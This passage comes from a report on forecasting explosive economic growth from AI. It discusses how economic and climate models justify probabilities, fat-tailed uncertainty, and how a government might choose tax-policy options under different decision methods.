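Published estimates of r for AI software support a median of either 1.2 or 0.9. Moving from 1.2 to 0.9 lowers the probability by 27 percentage points when the range is narrow, and the bottleneck model halves every probability. Ten thousand random draws would reproduce the 67% to within about one percentage point, but they would not help determine the median or how much weight to give the bottleneck model.

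Widening the range brings both probabilities closer to 50%. A forecaster who knows almost nothing about r except that its median is near 1 will therefore say about 50%, and so will one with precise evidence that r is very close to 1. But a new estimate of r = 1.5 would change the second forecaster's probability much less than the first's.

### Average and typical outcomes

Forecasters who agree on the probabilities can still report different forecasts, depending on whether they use the median or the mean. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the economy grows by 2% a year for the next 50 years and a 10% chance that it grows by 10% a year. Output rises 2.7-fold in the slow case and 117-fold in the fast one. The median outcome is the slow case, but the probability-weighted mean is 14 times today's output, and the fast case accounts for 83% of that mean.

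| Summary of the same forecast | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Median growth rate | 2% |
| Average growth rate | 2.8% |
| Constant growth rate that would produce average output | 5.4% |

If the chance of fast growth fell from 10% to 5%, expected output would fall by 40%, to 8.4 times today's level, but median output would stay the same. A survey that reports median forecasts can therefore miss a change of opinion that implies a large change in expected output.

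Whether the average is the right number depends on what it is used for. If climate change destroys 1% of output in 50 years, the damage in dollars is 44 times as large in the fast case, which again accounts for 83% of the expected loss. But people in the fast case are also 44 times as rich, so an extra dollar is worth less to them. If its value falls in proportion to income (γ = 1 in the interest-rate formula), the loss counts equally in both cases, and the fast case accounts for only 10% of the weighted total. With γ at 2, it accounts for less than 1%.

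## Whether such probabilities are justified, and what can be used instead

Every probability in the previous section combines model results with someone's judgement of how far to trust the models. Philosophers have asked what conclusions about the real world a simplified model can support, mainly in economics and climate science. Some of them propose standards by which the evidence does not justify assigning a 30% chance to explosive growth.

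### What an economic model can establish

*Credible Worlds* (Sugden 2001) examines two models. George Akerlof's describes a used-car market in which only the sellers know which cars are bad, and under his assumptions nobody trades. Thomas Schelling's places people of two colours on a checkerboard and lets them move if too few neighbours share their colour. Segregated neighbourhoods form even if everyone is fairly tolerant. Both results are theorems about invented places, and *Credible Worlds* points out that the statement that people on checkerboards would end up segregated has no empirical content.

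Applying such a theorem to real cities takes an inductive leap. A forecaster reasons that because a cause produces a result in the model and also operates in the real world, the result will probably occur there too. Schelling could at least observe that people care who their neighbours are. In the growth models, the cause is machines that do research with r above 1, which nobody has observed yet. The forecaster has to guess both that such machines will exist and that the economy will respond as the model does.

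Economists often justify applying a model's result to the real world by changing the model's assumptions and checking that the result survives. Davidson reasoned this way when he raised a probability from 80% to 90% because several rival theories also predict explosive growth. Sugden objects that such checks compare models only with other models. For example, replacing the squares in Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation with hexagons does not make it more like a real city such as Norwich. He prefers to ask whether a model credibly describes what could have been true. The University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling* quotes his condition that assumptions must "cohere with what is known about causal processes in the real world". Models of automated research meet this condition only in part. Economists have documented diminishing returns to research in many fields, but a research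 cycle that can shrink towards zero time does not fit what we know about experiments.

According to Çevik (2025), the dominant view among philosophers who think economic models explain anything, such as Till Grüne-Yanoff and Philippe Verreault-Julien, is that the models mostly give how-possibly explanations, which show how something could happen in principle, not how it does happen. Such a result can still change a probability. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that economics rules out explosive growth, and a 10% chance of such growth if it doesn't, so her overall probability is 5%. A sound model that produces explosive growth raises it to 10%, but a second model with the same result could not double it again.

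### Counting models, and the outcomes they omit

Climate scientists often turn a collection of models into a probability distribution. Katzav, Thompson and colleagues explain why this is risky in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections*. The collection is usually just the leading models that exist. Each team builds its best guess, so the results cluster, share errors and rarely cover the extremes. Trammell and Korinek's twelve cases, discussed in the first section, are not a representative sample of the possibilities either.

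Another objection, from the philosopher Corey Dethier's *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, is that agreement between models reliably confirms a hypothesis only if the rival hypotheses exclude one another. Many claims about AI and growth can be true together. For example, bottlenecks can slow an economy while automated research speeds it up, so ten models that include a research feedback loop are not evidence against bottlenecks.

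Nearly all the growth models in the earlier sections leave out catastrophe. Jones notes that weak links may slow AI's benefits and speed up its risks, because damage to one link can do great harm. For example, someone could use an AI that excels at programming to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A forecast that divides 100% among growth rates leaves out such events. If catastrophe has a 10% chance, a stated 30% chance of explosive growth should be scaled down to 27%.

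The omission matters more for decisions than for the percentages. Jones has also studied how much existential risk faster growth would justify. In a simplified version of that trade-off, people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it, and AI would raise consumption tenfold permanently, at a one-off risk of extinction. The largest risk worth taking is gain/(6 + gain), where the gain is the rise in well-being, measured in years of today's consumption. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income (γ = 1 in the interest-rate formula), the gain is ln 10, or 2.3, and the limit is 28%. With γ = 2, the gain is 0.9 and the limit is 13%, and even infinite income, the singularity of the growth models, would justify a risk of only 14%.

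### The dispute in climate science

Weather forecasters can justify their probabilities by checking that it rains on about 40% of the days to which they gave a 40% chance of rain. Katzav and colleagues treat repeated tests like this as the gold standard. They also accept probabilities that rest on extremely well-confirmed theory, such as gravitational theory, which astronomers can use to work out how much a simplified model of the solar system will err. Climate projections for late this century have neither kind of support, and Katzav and colleagues would prefer scientists not to attach probability distributions to them.

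Probabilities of explosive growth fail both tests more clearly. No economy has ever automated its research, and growth theory has no law as well established as gravity. Katzav and colleagues also suggest asking whether we believe the probabilities in a distribution. Davidson says his 30% might be 15% or 60% on another day, so he evidently doesn't believe it to the nearest ten points. Katzav and colleagues describe two plausible models of El Niño, the Pacific climate cycle, that give quite different probabilities for the same event. In that case, one can say only that there is evidence for both. Growth forecasters are in the same position with the semi-endogenous theory of research and the theory that research hits a ceiling.

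Experts can allow for such doubts by placing less confidence in a range of outcomes than the models imply. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) took the range covering 90% of model results for future temperature and judged it only "likely" to contain the real outcome, which it defines as a chance of at least 66%. Researchers who studied the effects of warming then typically considered only the models' range, which left out outcomes that the IPCC had given up to a one-in-three chance. Climate economists risk the same error if they estimate future damage from growth projections that exclude explosive growth.

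The IPCC also uses the same wording for different kinds of probability. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier finds that the panel calculates some likelihoods with frequentist statistics and others with Bayesian ones. He concludes that the words express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis according to some method. Similarly, Roodman's near-certainty of an explosion is the output of a fitted equation, while Davidson's 30% is a personal degree of belief.

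In *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, Dethier (2023) nevertheless defends the use of probabilities. He argues that all scientific models simplify and some are reliable anyway. Climate models dating back to the 1970s predicted the relation between greenhouse gases and temperature well. A scientist who treats model results as mere possibilities could say only that human emissions may have caused the observed warming, because the studies establishing that they did also rely on climate models. Dethier accepts that probabilities can overstate what we know, but argues that calling an outcome merely possible understates it.

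He also compares coarse language to rounding, which should be done at the end of a calculation. Suppose two steps in an argument each have a 90% chance. Together they have an 81% chance, which is still "likely" (at least 66%). Someone who first rounds each step to "likely" can conclude only that the combined chance is at least 44%.

Katzav replies in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* that his complaint is that scientists usually cannot tell what a model's past successes imply for its uncertain predictions, not that models simplify. Scientists cannot tell because the models are their main tool for working this out. His example is a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the ocean current system that warms northern Europe. Models from around 2010 produced a collapse only when scientists added about ten times as much fresh water as, by best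 estimates, caused past collapses. Nobody could tell how much this error affected projections for this century, and the models' success with twentieth-century temperatures did not help to answer that.

For growth after full automation, Katzav's argument is stronger than Dethier's. The three versions of Jones and Tonetti's historical run fit the past equally well and then diverge without limit, and no growth model has a record of predicting new conditions like that of the 1970s climate models. Dethier's argument is stronger for the next decade or so, when most of the economy will still resemble the one economists have measured.

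### Unknown structure and extreme outcomes

A fitted model can also give too little probability to extremes. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that uncertainty about a model's structural parameters fattens the tails of its predictions, even after the forecaster has learned all she can from the data.

Suppose growth averages 2% a year in a typical decade, varies from decade to decade by a standard deviation of one percentage point, and follows a bell curve. A forecaster who was certain of the average and the standard deviation would put the chance of a decade above 6% at 0.003%. But she has to estimate them from a limited number of decades. The true variation may be larger than her sample suggests, and if so, a very fast decade is far more probable. When she averages over all the values that fit her data, she gets a curve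 with fatter tails, known as Student's t distribution. The table is for a forecaster who starts with no opinion about either number.

| Decades in her sample | Chance that the next decade exceeds 6% a year |
|---|---|
| Unlimited (both numbers certain) | 0.003% |
| 15 | 0.08% |
| 5 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 3.7% |

The whole American record of steady growth covers roughly fifteen decades. A forecaster who thinks that only the last few decades resemble the future should use a row further down the table. The same correction raises the chance of a decade below −2% by the same amount.

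Weitzman's argument justifies some caution about very small probabilities, but it does not yield a figure like Davidson's because it assumes that the next decade comes from the same process as the earlier ones. A growth explosion after full automation would come from a change in that process.

The fat tail has a larger effect on averages. Output rises exponentially with the growth rate, but the tail of a t distribution shrinks only as a power of the growth rate. Average future output is therefore infinite unless the forecaster caps the growth rate, and then the average depends mostly on the cap. Weitzman studied damage from climate change, which existing knowledge cannot confine to a narrow range, and found that the effect of such uncertainty can outweigh the effect of discounting the future. In *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change*, he calls the probability of a disastrous collapse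 non-negligible even though it is "not objectively knowable".

### The case for numbers

People who decline to give a probability still have to act. Suppose an official could spend $10 billion on a precaution that would cut a possible loss from $400 billion to $150 billion, including the precaution's cost. If she turns it down to save money, she is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 4%. She may hold no such belief, since people also decide by habit or fixed rules, but anyone who wants to criticise her decision will have to discuss whether 4% is too low.

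Forecasters who decline to give probabilities tend to keep assuming the 2% trend. Most official projections use it, and budgets and pension plans rely on those projections. Dethier observes that a single best estimate is a probability distribution with all the probability on one value. By that reasoning, an agency that rejects Davidson's numbers as too speculative and plans for 2% has adopted a more extreme forecast than his.

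Assigning probabilities also makes the steps of an argument explicit. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mainly because they see history and technological change differently, and less because of facts about AI. In 1983 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge called a technological singularity inevitable while saying that its mechanism could not yet be predicted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made it depend on two conditions: that current trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 80% and 70%, and treats them as independent, has to put the chance of the transformation at 56%, well short of inevitable.

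Forecasts with dates and numbers can also turn out wrong. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and predicted that the rate of technological progress would resemble a line to infinity by 2025, which did not happen. We cannot score probabilities for this century in time for the scores to be useful, but we can score shorter-term ones. Suppose one forecaster gives each of twenty independent signs of acceleration, such as a doubling in the pace of AI research, a 20% chance of appearing within three years, and another gives each a 2% chance. If none appears, the evidence favours the second forecaster by about 58 to 1. That would discredit the first forecaster's short-term expectations, though not necessarily her view of 2080.

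### One decision under different methods

Suppose a country pays for pensions and hospitals mainly by taxing wages. If growth became explosive and the labour share collapsed, this revenue would collapse too. The government could wait; pass a law that moves taxes from wages to capital only if productivity grows by more than 5% for two consecutive years ("watch"); prepare a register of capital owners and an emergency payment system ("standby"); or reform taxes now. All the costs below are invented.

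| Option | Cost if growth stays near trend | Cost if growth becomes explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | $0 | $400 billion |
| Watch | $1.6 billion | $233 billion |
| Standby | $10 billion | $150 billion |
| Reform now | $60 billion | $40 billion |

The figures for "watch" assume that the signal appears in time on 60% of explosive paths, which limits the loss on those paths to $120 billion. They also assume a 1% chance of a false alarm, which triggers an unnecessary reform. Monitoring costs $1 billion.

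| Method | What the government needs | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the trend | One forecast | Wait |
| Single probability | A 10% chance of explosive growth | Standby |
| Scenarios without weights | A list of futures | None of the four ruled out |
| Range of probabilities | 3% to 28% | Watch or standby |
| Smallest possible regret | A list of futures and their costs | Reform now |
| Conditional forecast | An indicator and its reliability | Watch |

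With a single probability, the government can compare the average cost of each option. At 10%, "standby" costs an average of $24.0 billion and "watch" $24.7 billion. Waiting has the lowest average cost if the probability is below 1%, watching from 1% to 9%, preparing the standby system from 9% to 31%, and reform above 31%. A rough estimate is therefore often enough. The best option is the same at 12% and 25%, but Davidson's change from 15% to 60% would alter it.

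Presenting scenarios without probabilities avoids false precision, but it doesn't settle the choice here, because no option is cheaper than another in both futures. In practice, readers tend to supply their own probabilities, and anyone who treats the two futures as equally likely will choose to reform now. Katzav and colleagues also warn that "high", "medium" and "low" cases can give the impression of covering the whole range of outcomes.

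Some prefer possibility theory, a formal way of ranking outcomes without probabilities. Each outcome gets a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, at least one outcome gets 1, and a group of outcomes is as possible as its most possible member. This represents ignorance better than probabilities do. A forecaster who knows nothing and divides probability equally among slower, steady and explosive growth gives explosive growth a probability of one third. If she then splits explosive growth into cases with and without a singularity, its total probability rises to one half, although she has learned nothing. In possibility theory, she gives every outcome degree 1 both before and after the split. But a government cannot work out how much to spend on preparing for explosive growth from a ranking that only places it as more remote than steady growth.

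A range of probabilities can still be used in calculations, and it reflects some of the uncertainty. The two economists in the first section of this report, who agreed on every theorem, estimated 3% and 28%. Within that range, "watch" or "standby" is always cheapest, so the government can rule out waiting and immediate reform. Katzav and colleagues think ranges are better than single numbers but do not solve the main problem, because the limits are also judgements. If two more economists estimated 0.5% and 40%, the government could no longer rule out any of the four options.

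Robust methods are used to find an option that does tolerably well in every future. A common version is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between an option's cost and the cost of the best option in the same future. The maximum regret is $60 billion for immediate reform, $110 billion for "standby", about $193 billion for "watch" and $360 billion for waiting. Immediate reform is therefore the choice, and would be even if explosive growth had a one-in-a-million chance. This method avoids the argument about probabilities, but the result depends heavily on which futures are listed, and a single far-fetched one can decide it.

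With conditional forecasts, the government does not yet need a probability of explosive growth, only an estimate of how often the indicator would appear with and without explosive growth. The drawback is that the indicator may appear too late. If it appeared in time on 30% of explosive paths instead of 60%, "watch" would cost $317 billion in the event of explosive growth, and it would be the cheapest option only if the probability of explosive growth were between about 2% and 5%.
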